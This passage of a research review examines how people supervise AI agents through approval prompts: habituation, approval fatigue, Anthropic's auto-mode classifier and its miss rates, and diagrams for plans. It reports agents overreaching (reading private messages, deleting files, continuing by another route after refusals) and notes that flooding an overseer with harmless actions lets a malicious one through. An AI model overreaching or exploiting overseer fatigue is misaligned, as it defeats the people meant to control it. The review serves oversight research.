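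Practitioners mostly learn what an agent is doing by examining its work. In the survey, 73.9% said they reviewed its changes by hand and 67.0% said they checked its logs or reasoning. One interviewee said, "I only understand the output of what it's giving me and only observable things." Interviewees were less sure how agents decide what to do and when to ask permission, what happens to their own data, which files an agent has opened, and what its subagents (helper agents it starts) are doing.

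An overseer has no output to examine before approving an action. One interviewee approved an action, and the agent did something the interviewee didn't expect.

The 107 survey participants who answered questions about permission requests could select more than one way of handling them. Nearly half (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Some looked mainly at the file named in the request (31.8%) or at the command or title (25.2%). Many also used rules of thumb about risk.

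| Feature of the request | Response | Share of practitioners |
|---|---|---|
| It only reads data | More likely to allow | 98.1% |
| The agent works in a controlled or isolated environment | More likely to allow | 82.2% |
| The access has clear limits | More likely to allow | 81.3% |
| It deletes files | Less likely to allow | 69.2% |
| It doesn't fit the task | Less likely to allow | 67.3% |
| It gives access to sensitive data | Never allow | 61.7% |
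| It gives the agent full administrator access | Never allow | 56.1% |

These rules are sensible, but they work only when the request shows the relevant feature, and commands such as `python3 setup.py` and `cargo build` don't show it. Reading can also do serious harm, so the near-universal preference for read-only requests could be misplaced when the data is private.

The survey also relies on practitioners' self-reports. Fewer than half said they read the requests carefully, but in answer to another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions.

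### People without software backgrounds

Yan had 113 people who did not work in software supervise the assistant through the same simulated day. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's goals and seven were overreach. Thirty-four participants decided on every action. Another 44 decided only on the 10 actions that a language model had referred to them, including all seven overreaching ones.

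The remaining 35 set rules before the day began. They chose "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" or "Never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The rules describe consequences in everyday words, so they might seem ideal for people who can't read commands.

Participants with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who decided on every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They chose "Ask me first" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 instances of overreach that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and 15 ran automatically.

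| Overreach | Approved by people who decided on every action | Approved by people with rules, when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 100% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 74% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 65% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 59% |
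| Post publicly that the user is traveling | 21% | 48% |

The last column leaves out people whose rule had already allowed or blocked the action. For example, people whose rule blocked an assistant from reading their messages didn't get that request, so the people who did may have been more open to it. This can't explain the group's weaker protection overall, because that comparison includes everything the rules blocked automatically.

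Yan recruited some of the participants with rules later, without random assignment, but found a similar gap of 25.0 points after excluding them. The experiment can't show why people with rules approved more overreach, but they may have felt the rules had already dealt with the serious risks.

### Misunderstanding or acceptance

At the end, participants rated from one to seven how clearly they thought they had understood what each decision allowed or denied. Yan found no reliable difference between the three groups, but doesn't report the average ratings. So the group that allowed the most overreach was not detectably less sure of its understanding, though the ratings don't show whether participants' understanding was correct.

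Participants who approved a request as plain as "Read your private messages" probably understood it, but they may have missed that it was outside the task, or noticed and not minded. Approving it also had no real consequences, because the simulation didn't access anyone's accounts.

Before the simulated day, Yan asked participants how they would want an assistant to handle eight situations, including several in which it did something they hadn't asked for. In 56 cases, a participant answered "Never" to one of these but later received a request for the same kind of action. They approved the action in 24 of those cases.

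Participants may have changed their minds once they saw a specific action, but the wording also differed. The earlier question described private messages "which you didn't ask it to touch", whereas the request was only "Read your private messages", so participants had to work out for themselves that the action was outside the task. This fits the idea that many understood the action but didn't compare it with what they had asked for. Yan could test this by adding "You didn't ask for this" to some of the requests.

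Participants also reviewed the actions that had gone ahead and marked each one "Fine with it", "Not what I wanted" or "Not sure". These answers could help show whether people accepted overreach or approved it by mistake, but the paper doesn't report them. It would be even better to ask people, before they decide, what the action will do and whether it is part of the task. Someone who answers both correctly and still approves overreach has knowingly accepted it.

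### Mistaken beliefs about the agent

People can also misunderstand the agent itself. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use OpenAI's Operator or a similar agent, Manus, to plan a holiday, make slides or budget $2,000. Most participants used chatbots often, but none had used an agent.

Some participants didn't understand what the agent was asking them to do. Operator repeatedly asked one participant to press "Take Over" and sign in to Google Slides so that it could continue, but the participant thought it was asking them to make the slides. Another complained, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me." An overseer who misunderstands the question on an approval screen could likewise give the wrong answer even if they understand the action.

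Fourteen participants ran into an operational error, such as a website blocking the agent as a suspected bot. Operator generally froze without an error message, and many people didn't realize anything had failed. Others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. One participant wondered whether Manus would work faster if it hid its log.

The agents also used unfamiliar methods for ordinary tasks, sometimes writing slides in HTML, the language of web pages. This surprised one participant and made another feel left out of the process. Both participants could judge a finished slide but not the steps that produced it.

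Participants still found the agents easy to use, with average scores between 70 and 91 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire. People can therefore give an agent high usability ratings despite serious misunderstandings.

People who can see an agent's activity may still misinterpret it. In *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents* (2025), many participants missed quick actions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart, and couldn't accurately recall what the agent had done. One mistook the page's accessibility tree, a text outline of its buttons and other elements, for the agent's reasoning.

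Shome and his co-authors didn't include a group of experienced users, so their study can't show which of these mistakes technical knowledge would prevent. Technical knowledge doesn't remove all uncertainty, though. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals.

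Refusing a command doesn't necessarily stop the agent from pursuing the same goal. If the shop owner refused the rsync command, the agent might propose a different command that would also clear the server's folder. A programmer would probably recognize that both commands would do this, but the owner might not.

### What expertise buys

Few studies give technical and non-technical people the same requests, so differences between the groups are easy to confuse with differences between the tasks. Yan's participants approved about 40% of overreach when they decided on every action, while the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues missed about 61% of silent defects. This doesn't mean non-programmers are better overseers, because understanding "Post publicly that you're going traveling" is much easier than finding an error in code that passes its tests.

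Joshi's experiment on agent failures included both technical and non-technical people, and the gap between them was much smaller with the full system than with a raw trace. Good explanations may therefore make up for some missing expertise, at least when people already know something has gone wrong.

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), Ma, Koedinger and colleagues gave 20 professionals (designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists) the same agent and the same 30-minute task. They had to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company, using data that doesn't record who left.

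The instructions pointed out this gap. If no one intervened, the agent typically used the employees' other data to make up a rule for who had "left", then trained the model to predict the result from the same data. The model could appear more than 90% accurate just by learning that rule.

Participants with more data-science expertise more often broke the task into parts and questioned the agent's assumptions. Those with less expertise tended to delegate important decisions and had trouble evaluating the results. People who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to submit an invalid solution. Of the 15 submissions that included a trained model, 11 had the circular error. Ma and colleagues offer these findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test, since 20 people are too few to separate the effects of expertise from other differences.

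Expertise seems to help people decide what to check and recognize a mistake when they see it. It doesn't ensure that they check, and experts who check may get less done. General technical skill also isn't enough for an overseer to know what is on a particular server or what its owner wants.

An approval screen can supply some of this missing knowledge, such as what the rsync command does and which files it would delete. But it can't show which of those files matter to the owner, so a hired programmer would still need to ask whether the owner wants to keep anything that exists only on the server.

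## How repeated requests affect reading

People may not read an approval request even when it states every consequence in plain words. Each request interrupts other work, and approving has nearly always turned out to be right because most requests are harmless. Approving without reading also rarely has visible consequences. If the shop owner approves 59 harmless requests without reading them, the results look the same as if the owner had read them all, but approving the sixtieth might delete the photographs.

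Many developers approve some agent actions without close review, even if they review code carefully or know about the dangers. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. It was 70% among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, compared with 43% among those who didn't. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users could both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

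### Habituation, fatigue and deliberate skimming

The term "approval fatigue" covers at least three processes, and each calls for a different remedy.

Habituation is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports that it happens without awareness and that attention partly returns after a rest. Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit, which is an automatic action, such as clicking "Allow" whenever a prompt appears.

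Fatigue, in the narrower sense, means people have more to process than their time or energy allows. A tired overseer would read even an unfamiliar request badly.

An overseer can also decide to skim. *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) argues that people who ignore security advice are making a rational choice, because the effort of following it generally outweighs the harm the attacks would do them. Suppose reading a request takes 20 seconds and one request in 10,000 would do damage. The overseer would spend about 56 hours reading to prevent one incident. That is worthwhile if the incident would destroy the only copy of the customers' photographs, but not if it would delete a file that the owner can restore in a minute. The overseer has to decide whether to read a request before knowing how much damage it could do.

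Vance and colleagues tested habituation by having 102 students install and rank apps on their own phones for three weeks. Before each installation, the students saw a list of permissions. They had been told to refuse any app that requested one of four risky permissions, such as deleting their photos, and had passed a quiz on those four. They refused 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% at the end. Refusals fell to 55% when the warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% when their appearance kept changing.

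The students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, and more than a third of those were risky, so neither overload nor the rarity of danger explains the decline well. They may have learned that nothing bad happened when they installed a risky app, but that wouldn't explain why changing the warning's appearance helped.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 clinicians responded to software reminders about recommended care. Clinicians were 30% less likely to act on a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit. They were also less likely to act when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. But responses to six new reminders did not decline over the following months, although habituation would predict a decline, and clinicians who saw more patients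 did not ignore more reminders. These are correlations, but they suggest that removing repeats could help more than redesigning the reminders.

The longest record of people reviewing agents' work is similarly hard to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public projects in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Reviewers also made fewer comments on the code as they gained experience, while approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell. The researchers favor habituation as the explanation, but the agents may have improved, and better code would give reviewers less to comment on or reject.

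*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) used the same data and found that the comments remained about as varied, specific and constructive as before. This is some evidence against a general loss of attention, although someone who approves code without reading it may leave no comment to analyze.

### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

The most direct evidence on approval requests comes from an experiment described in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The participants were 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behavior it measured. Approving the prompt didn't run anything dangerous.

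Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Auto mode, Anthropic's automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts give this breakdown:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers would have added little protection beyond the check, because they caught only six of the 116 commands it missed.

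Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance stayed the same. Habituation or fatigue could explain the decline, but so could differences between testers, since people who approve quickly may get through more prompts. The larger problem is that more than 80% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. They may already have been in the habit of approving prompts.

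The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code, so they had little to lose. Some may have reasonably assumed that no command could do harm there. People might be more careful with their own projects, or less careful when nobody is evaluating them.

The experiment did not measure comprehension, so it can't show how many of the testers who approved the command had read or understood it. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers refused or the check blocked in this experiment, so we can't tell how well either distinguished harmful commands from harmless ones.

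Anthropic sells the product that contains the check, which gives it an interest in the result. Willison (2026), in a blog post, agrees that constantly asking for confirmation doesn't lead to safe behavior, but points out that the check missed 11% of the commands. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claim that auto mode resists malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.

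### Why people reject more plans than actions

In ordinary use of Claude Code, people approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of plans. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate suggests that many users click through prompts by reflex. The rate alone can't show this, because if 1% of requests were bad, an overseer who read every request and judged it correctly would still approve 99%.

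The difference between actions and plans is more informative, but it has several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Why people would reject more plans | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer reading | A plan appears once, before the work starts, instead of repeatedly during it | Reading times adjusted for length, or eye tracking |
| Easier comprehension | A plan uses ordinary sentences, while a prompt may show only a command | Questions about what will happen, asked before the decision |
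| More to disagree with | A plan contains many choices, and rejecting it is a way to ask for changes | Users' reasons for rejecting, and independent judgments of how many plans and actions had faults |

All three could be true at once. Researchers could separate them better by planting the same fault, such as deleting the customers' photographs, in both a plan and a single request. If people caught the deletion equally often in each, plans are probably rejected more often because they contain more to disagree with. The researchers would also need sound plans and harmless actions for comparison.

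People can reject many plans and still fail to single out the flawed ones. In He, Demartini and Gadiraju's experiment with everyday tasks, people who couldn't edit the plans trusted flawed ones as often as perfect ones.

Some people may stop reading individual prompts because they have found another way to supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that more experienced users give it more autonomy. But *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's analysis as reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to stepping in when something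 goes wrong. Stepping in later could work well for code that the user can restore, but not when a command deletes the only copy of something.

Software that learns from past approvals could easily treat inattentive approvals as signs of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that people who repeatedly approve requests may be acting out of habit, fatigue or pressure to get on with their work.

### When more requests make an agent less safe

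If attention is limited, asking a person about more actions can let more harmful ones through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a simple formula for an overseer's reliability:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the overseer catches a harmful action in request number ℓ, and C is the number of requests the overseer can handle before attention declines. If C is 25, the overseer catches every harmful action in the first 25 requests. After that, the chance drops by two percentage points with each request until it reaches 20% at request 65 and stays there.

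Suppose that an agent proposes 200 actions in a day and ten are harmful. Software sends the riskiest-looking actions to the overseer and lets the others run. If it sends ten, it includes four of the harmful actions. If it sends 40, it includes eight, and if it sends all 200, it includes all ten. Assuming that the harmful actions are spread evenly through the requests, the formula gives these averages:

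| Requests sent | Harmful actions among them | Average chance of catching each | Harmful actions caught | Harmful actions that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 40 | 8 | 94% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 200 | 10 | 38% | 3.8 | 6.2 |

Sending the overseer 40 requests is much safer than sending ten, because the software misses fewer harmful actions. But sending all 200 is slightly less safe than sending ten, because the overseer is inattentive for most of them.

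Turan found the same pattern with a set of 125 agent actions, most of them hard to judge. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the overseer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was sent. An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action behind harmless ones. In Turan's simulation, 50 harmless actions were enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success against a policy that sent most routine actions for approval.

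This is modeling, not an experiment with people. Turan assumed the rate at which attention declines, and the result follows from that assumption.

The model probably greatly overestimates how many harmful actions new overseers catch. If they behaved like Anthropic's testers, they might refuse 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. In the example above, they would catch about 1.4 of the ten harmful actions with 40 requests and 0.8 with 200. Fewer requests would still be better, but at least eight harmful actions would run either way. Reducing the number of requests therefore isn't enough if people don't read or understand the ones that remain.

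### Automated review instead of prompts

Anthropic has responded by having software, rather than the user, review most actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced this feature as a research preview in March 2026. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans from August 14. On October 22, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on those plans the following week. OpenAI's Codex has a similar mode called Auto-review.

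Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the original design. The agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. For most other actions, a separate model uses the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide whether to block the action. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, which protects it from malicious instructions in web pages and files. But if the agent had listed the files on the shop's server, the check couldn't have taken into account that the list included photographs.

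When the check blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

In early tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's employees, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it could misread "Publish the new version" as permission to delete everything else on the server. Yan cites a separate test in which automated permission systems missed some overreach when the requests were deliberately ambiguous.

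Anthropic has since given the check more information about the user's environment. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with artificial attacks, and it missed 7% of them after the changes, down from 12% before.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These sessions are closer to everyday use than the tester experiment, but a model graded the harm, and people who chose auto mode may have had different tasks or habits. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

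### Fewer requests and the loss of practice

If software handles the routine actions, the remaining requests should be more worth reading. In the earlier example, an overseer had to read for 56 hours to find one harmful request in 10,000. If one request in ten were harmful, finding one would take about three minutes.

The remaining requests should also look different from routine messages. *The Fog of Warnings* reports three experiments on how habituation to ordinary notifications carries over to security warnings. The effect was smaller when the warnings looked different or required a different kind of response. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that are hard to undo. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted agents to stop for a check before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when their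 instructions were ambiguous.

The main objection is that overseers who rarely make decisions lose the ability to make them well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* bases this argument on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operators are to take over when it fails. An overseer who gets one request a day may not have followed the agent's work, yet that request is likely to be one of the hardest. A programmer who no longer writes commands may also forget what `--delete` does.

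Most of the paper's evidence comes from other uses of AI and automation, not from experiments on approval requests. Returning to a prompt for every action probably wouldn't solve the problem, because people who approve hundreds of requests without reading them don't get much practice. The paper recommends working regularly without AI, reviewing related actions as a group, and monitoring whether people spend less time on reviews while approving just as much.

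It also recommends planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them. This would give overseers practice and more reason to read, because dangerous-looking requests would be less rare. But it is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the results to judge staff. A shop owner who works alone would need the agent's developer to plant the errors and make sure that approving one did not delete anything.

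## Whether findings from fixed instructions hold for open-ended plans

Overseers who read a plan carefully still need a display they can understand. A designer who wanted to add pictures to approval requests could defend the idea with a short argument:

1. People understand instructions better when they get both text and pictures.
2. An agent's plan resembles a set of instructions.
3. People should therefore understand an agent's plan better when they get both text and pictures.

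The claim that pictures help people follow instructions is true on average but not in every case. Students made far fewer errors with text and drawings in the first loading-cart experiment, but drawings on medicine labels in Toronto made no overall difference. The claim that a plan resembles instructions is weaker. Both consist of steps, but they differ in at least six ways that could change how much pictures help.

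| Fixed instructions | An agent's open-ended plan | Likely effect on the benefit of adding pictures |
|---|---|---|
| The reader carries out the steps | The overseer judges the steps | Smaller |
| Designers can test the pictures beforehand | Software makes new pictures for each plan | Smaller |
| The text and pictures match | The text and pictures may disagree | Smaller, unless the overseer notices |
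| The steps have a fixed order | The plan may branch | Larger, at least for trained readers |
| The content stays the same | The agent may revise the plan | Smaller, unless the display marks the changes |
| There is a known right answer | The user's wishes may change | Unclear, and harder to measure |

### Following steps and judging them

People who follow instructions can check their work as they go, which an overseer approving a plan can't do. Glock and colleagues report that people who checked their work, or who paid attention to detail, left fewer errors in their models but took longer.

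Judging an agent's work is hard even when there is something to check. Programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues could test their agent's code and still missed many silent defects. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced the evidence that would have exposed the defect, and others misread the evidence they had. A clearer display might have helped those who misread the evidence, but probably not those who never produced it.

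Research on business processes is a more direct comparison, because auditors have to judge procedures that other people will carry out. *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types* (Ritchi, Jans and colleagues, 2020) tested 83 experts and 84 novices on two company procedures, one for receiving goods and one for buying and paying for them. Each person read one procedure as text and the other as a flowchart in BPMN, a standard notation with boxes for activities and diamonds for decisions. The table gives average scores for the purchasing procedure, the more complex of the two.

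| Task | Experts, flowchart | Experts, text | Novices, flowchart | Novices, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find facts and sequences (out of 20) | 18.3 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 10.3 |
| Draw inferences (out of 10) | 7.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| Fill in missing words from memory (out of 17) | 10.3 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 12.2 |

Flowcharts were much better for finding facts, such as which step comes next. They were also somewhat better for inferences in this procedure, but not in the one for receiving goods. Text did better in the memory test, but that result is weaker evidence for text because the missing words came from the text version.

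Participants also had to list the risks in each procedure, the task closest to an overseer's job. The format did not significantly affect their accuracy or speed on this task. In an earlier experiment that Ritchi and colleagues cite, students assessed risks as accurately with text as with diagrams, but they were faster with text.

Diagrams may still help people judge a plan. Participants listed the risks after the description had disappeared from the screen, whereas an overseer can usually reread a request. The researchers also excluded more than half of the 345 people who finished, mainly because of unusual timings and other outliers. But a large advantage in finding facts doesn't guarantee any advantage in spotting what could go wrong.

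A flowchart may also help less when the reader has the proposer's own account of the work. Bierstaker, Hunton and Thibodeau (2009), in *Do Client-Prepared Internal Control Documentation and Business Process Flowcharts Help or Hinder*, asked 395 experienced auditors to find missing controls (safeguards such as requiring a second signature on large payments) in a company's procedures. The auditors received either the company's own list of its controls or a blank form, and some in each group also received a flowchart.

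Auditors given a flowchart and a blank form, instead of the company's list of existing controls, found significantly more missing controls than any other group. The other three groups did not differ, so the flowchart helped only auditors who hadn't received the list. One plausible reason is that a list of existing controls directs attention to what is there. An agent's written plan could do the same, and most approval screens would show a picture beside that plan, much like the flowchart and list that auditors received together without benefit.

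Bierstaker and colleagues recommend that auditors finish their own evaluation before reading the client's. An overseer could similarly write down the changes they expect before opening the plan. A shop owner who had written "new pages and new prices" might be more likely to question a step that deletes files. Nobody appears to have tested this with agents, and writing down expectations would be too much work for routine requests.

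### New pictures and possible contradictions

Careful design can make complicated rules easier to understand. Passera (2018), in *Flowcharts, Swimlanes, and Timelines*, turned the standard terms of Finnish public service contracts into 23 diagrams. Civil servants who handle such contracts answered questions about the terms faster and more accurately with the diagrams than with the original prose. These readers were not engineers. The diagrams also included words, so the result is evidence for combining text and pictures.

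But Passera's guide explained a single document, with one diagram for each topic. A designer can spend weeks improving such a guide because thousands of people may use it. An agent's plan may have only one reader, who has to decide within a minute. Even carefully drawn medicine pictographs often failed comprehension tests, so untested pictures should help less on average.

Developers could reduce this problem by testing the rules for drawing pictures instead of each picture. If software always shows deleted files in the same place and color, researchers can check once whether people understand that convention. They would still need to test it on many plans, since a layout that works for five files may become unreadable with 500. None of the studies discussed here compares tested pictures with pictures software made for a new plan.

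The Cornell researchers also made sure that their text and drawings agreed, which an agent's developer can't take for granted. A contradiction could alert an overseer to a problem, but only if the overseer notices it and knows which version to believe. When the log and the browser showed different numbers of items, the person ordering pizza through Magentic-UI believed the log.

According to Passera, contract writers can include a rule that the text prevails if it conflicts with a diagram. This can settle a dispute afterwards, but it doesn't help a reader who has looked only at the diagram. The rule would also be wrong for an approval request, because both the text and the diagram have to match the tool call. It is safer for the software to build both from the tool call and its predicted effects. They would then be less likely to contradict each other, though both could still leave out the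 same consequence.

### Branches and conditions

Assembly instructions usually have one order. An agent's plan may depend on what happens along the way:

```
Copy the new pages
        |
Is the disk full? -- no --> Check the live website
        |
       yes
        |
Delete the largest files --> Copy the pages again
```

In writing, this would be "Copy the new pages. If the disk is full, delete the largest files and try again. Then check the live website." One condition is easy to follow in a sentence, but Holland and Rose note in *A Comparison of Prose and Algorithms for Presenting Complex Instructions* that conditional instructions become very difficult to process as their structure grows more complex.

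Diagrams should have an advantage over text when a plan branches. Readers of text have to search line by line and remember where each condition leads, while a diagram connects each decision directly to its outcomes. But readers have to know what the diagram's symbols mean.

In *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions* (2012), Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues tested written procedures and flowcharts on 196 students. The eight procedures were for running projects at an imaginary financial company. In one of them, a team reviews a document and sends the work back to an earlier step if it finds errors. The researchers checked that the written procedures and flowcharts contained the same information.

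The 155 students in the Netherlands and Germany had training in process diagrams. The other 41, who were taking various courses at the University of Sydney, had none. All of them answered the same six multiple-choice questions three times. The first time, they had read only about the company's products, so their scores reflected guesses and background knowledge. They answered again after reading the procedures in one format, then again after reading them in the other. The researchers randomly assigned the order of the formats. The table's scores for trained students combine the averages from the Dutch and German universities.

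| Students | Order of formats | Before reading | After one format | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained (87) | Flowcharts, then text | 1.93 | 3.33 | 3.13 |
| Trained (68) | Text, then flowcharts | 1.75 | 2.74 | 3.10 |
| Untrained (19) | Flowcharts, then text | 2.05 | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| Untrained (22) | Text, then flowcharts | 1.86 | 2.68 | 3.55 |

Both groups learned significantly from text, but only the trained students learned significantly from flowcharts alone. The untrained students' scores rose by about 0.4 points with flowcharts and 0.8 with text. The difference between the formats was not significant in such a small group, so the result doesn't show that untrained people can't understand flowcharts. The trained and untrained students also lived in different countries and studied different subjects, so training may not fully explain why the groups' results differed.

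Adding flowcharts after text significantly improved scores in both groups, but adding text after flowcharts did not. Answering the same questions for the third time should have helped with either order, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the text taught readers enough about the procedures to make sense of the flowcharts. Ottensooser and colleagues recommend text first, followed by an equivalent diagram.

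That advice suits the shop owner better than a trained analyst, since trained students scored about as well with flowcharts alone as with both formats. Even the best group averaged only 3.55 correct answers out of six. The questions were about facts, such as what happens if a project's scope changes, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have recognized a bad procedure.

Asking people whether they like diagrams may be a poor way to choose a format for them. Students learned more if they often worked with flowcharts, but not if they merely felt comfortable with them. Students who read a lot of fiction gained more from the written procedures and less from the flowcharts.

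*The Effectiveness of Business Process Visualisations* (2025), a literature review, reports that people prefer BPMN diagrams but that only experienced readers understand processes better with them. It cites a single study for the claim about experience. Color highlighting seems to help novices, which is encouraging for approval screens because software can add it automatically.

Some plans give the agent a set of rules and let it do the work in many different orders, rather than specifying a sequence of steps with branches. For example, the shop owner might tell the agent never to delete anything in `uploads` and to check the home page after every upload. *Investigating Differences between Graphical and Textual Declarative Process Models* (Haisjackl and Zugal, 2015) reports an experiment on processes of this kind, so it is unusually relevant to open-ended plans. Haisjackl and Zugal expected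 that text might work better than diagrams, because the diagrams use symbols that look like those in ordinary flowcharts but have different meanings.

| | Diagram | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, first process | 77% | 82% |
| Correct answers, second process | 82% | 63% |
| Correct answers overall | 79% | 74% |
| Average time, first process | 28 min | 37 min |
| Average time, second process | 15 min | 24 min |

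Readers were faster with the diagrams for both processes, but more accurate for only one. The experiment had only nine participants, all students who had attended a lecture on the notation and practiced using it. The text was also unusually awkward. It consisted of a list of activities, a list of rules and a third list connecting the two, so readers had to keep switching between them. Ordinary sentences might have worked better.

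Experiments with programmers have had mixed results too. Ramsey, Atwood and Van Doren's *Flowcharts vs. Program Design Languages* compared flowcharts with a structured form of English that resembles code. The researchers found no consistent difference in how well people understood program designs, either soon after reading or later, and people slightly preferred the text. But in a 1989 experiment by David Scanlan, people needed significantly less time to understand algorithms as flowcharts than as pseudocode, an informal text version of a program, according to the software blog Modeling Languages. Scanlan thought that flaws in earlier experiments might have hidden the advantage of flowcharts.

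Ritchi and colleagues list 18 comparisons of text and visual formats between 1972 and 2016, on tasks ranging from logic puzzles to finding missing controls. Eight favored the visual format on accuracy, three favored text, two favored a combination and five were inconclusive. Counting studies this way gives a small experiment as much weight as a large one and can hide what each one measured. For example, Ritchi and colleagues list the experiment by Ramsey and colleagues as favoring text, although comprehension was about the same with both formats.

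These results support using diagrams for plans with several branches, with a written version first for people who don't normally read diagrams. The diagram of the website update makes the path to the deletion easier to find, but the owner still couldn't tell from it that "the largest files" might be customers' photographs, so the label has to describe what would be deleted.

### Plans and wishes that change

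Assembly instructions stay the same while a person follows them, but an agent may replace the rest of its plan after one failed step. The overseer then has to understand the new plan and notice how it differs from the one they approved.

*Plover* (2026) describes a system for steering agents that operate ordinary software through its windows and buttons. Its developers tried an early version with six people and concluded that the interface should clearly distinguish new plans from existing ones and show a short summary of each new plan, with full descriptions of its steps also available. One participant trusted the system most while it was carrying out actions and least when it was generating plans.

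The test didn't compare text with pictures, so it doesn't show how changes to a plan affect the usefulness of pictures. Pictures could help by putting the old and new plans side by side with the changes marked. They could also mislead an overseer who remembers the old picture and assumes it still applies. If the interface uses both text and pictures, the software also has to update both whenever the plan changes.

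The user's wishes can also change. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw people revise their idea of a correct result while the agent worked, and one person noticed an error in a list of recipes but accepted it. A picture could cause such a change. The shop owner might see the photographs marked for deletion, realize that nobody has visited the gallery in years, and decide to delete them.

This makes it harder to say whether the owner made the right decision, but not whether the owner understood the action. Whether the command deletes 3,000 photographs doesn't depend on what the owner wants. Findings about how well people understand instructions may therefore apply to the literal action and its consequences, even when they don't apply to whether the action is what the user wants.

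### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have shown people the same open-ended agent plans as text, as pictures and as both. Several studies are similar in some respects.

Nguyen (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, had people look for errors in a language model's solutions to math problems. They detected 73.5% of errors with ordinary text, 80.6% with interactive text, 82.5% with an interactive program and 85.6% with an interactive graph. Making the text interactive therefore produced 7.1 of the graph's 12.1 points of improvement over ordinary text, and the graph itself may have added only about five. Unlike an open-ended plan, a math solution has a right answer that doesn't depend on the reader's wishes, and checking it doesn't require knowing what is on a server.

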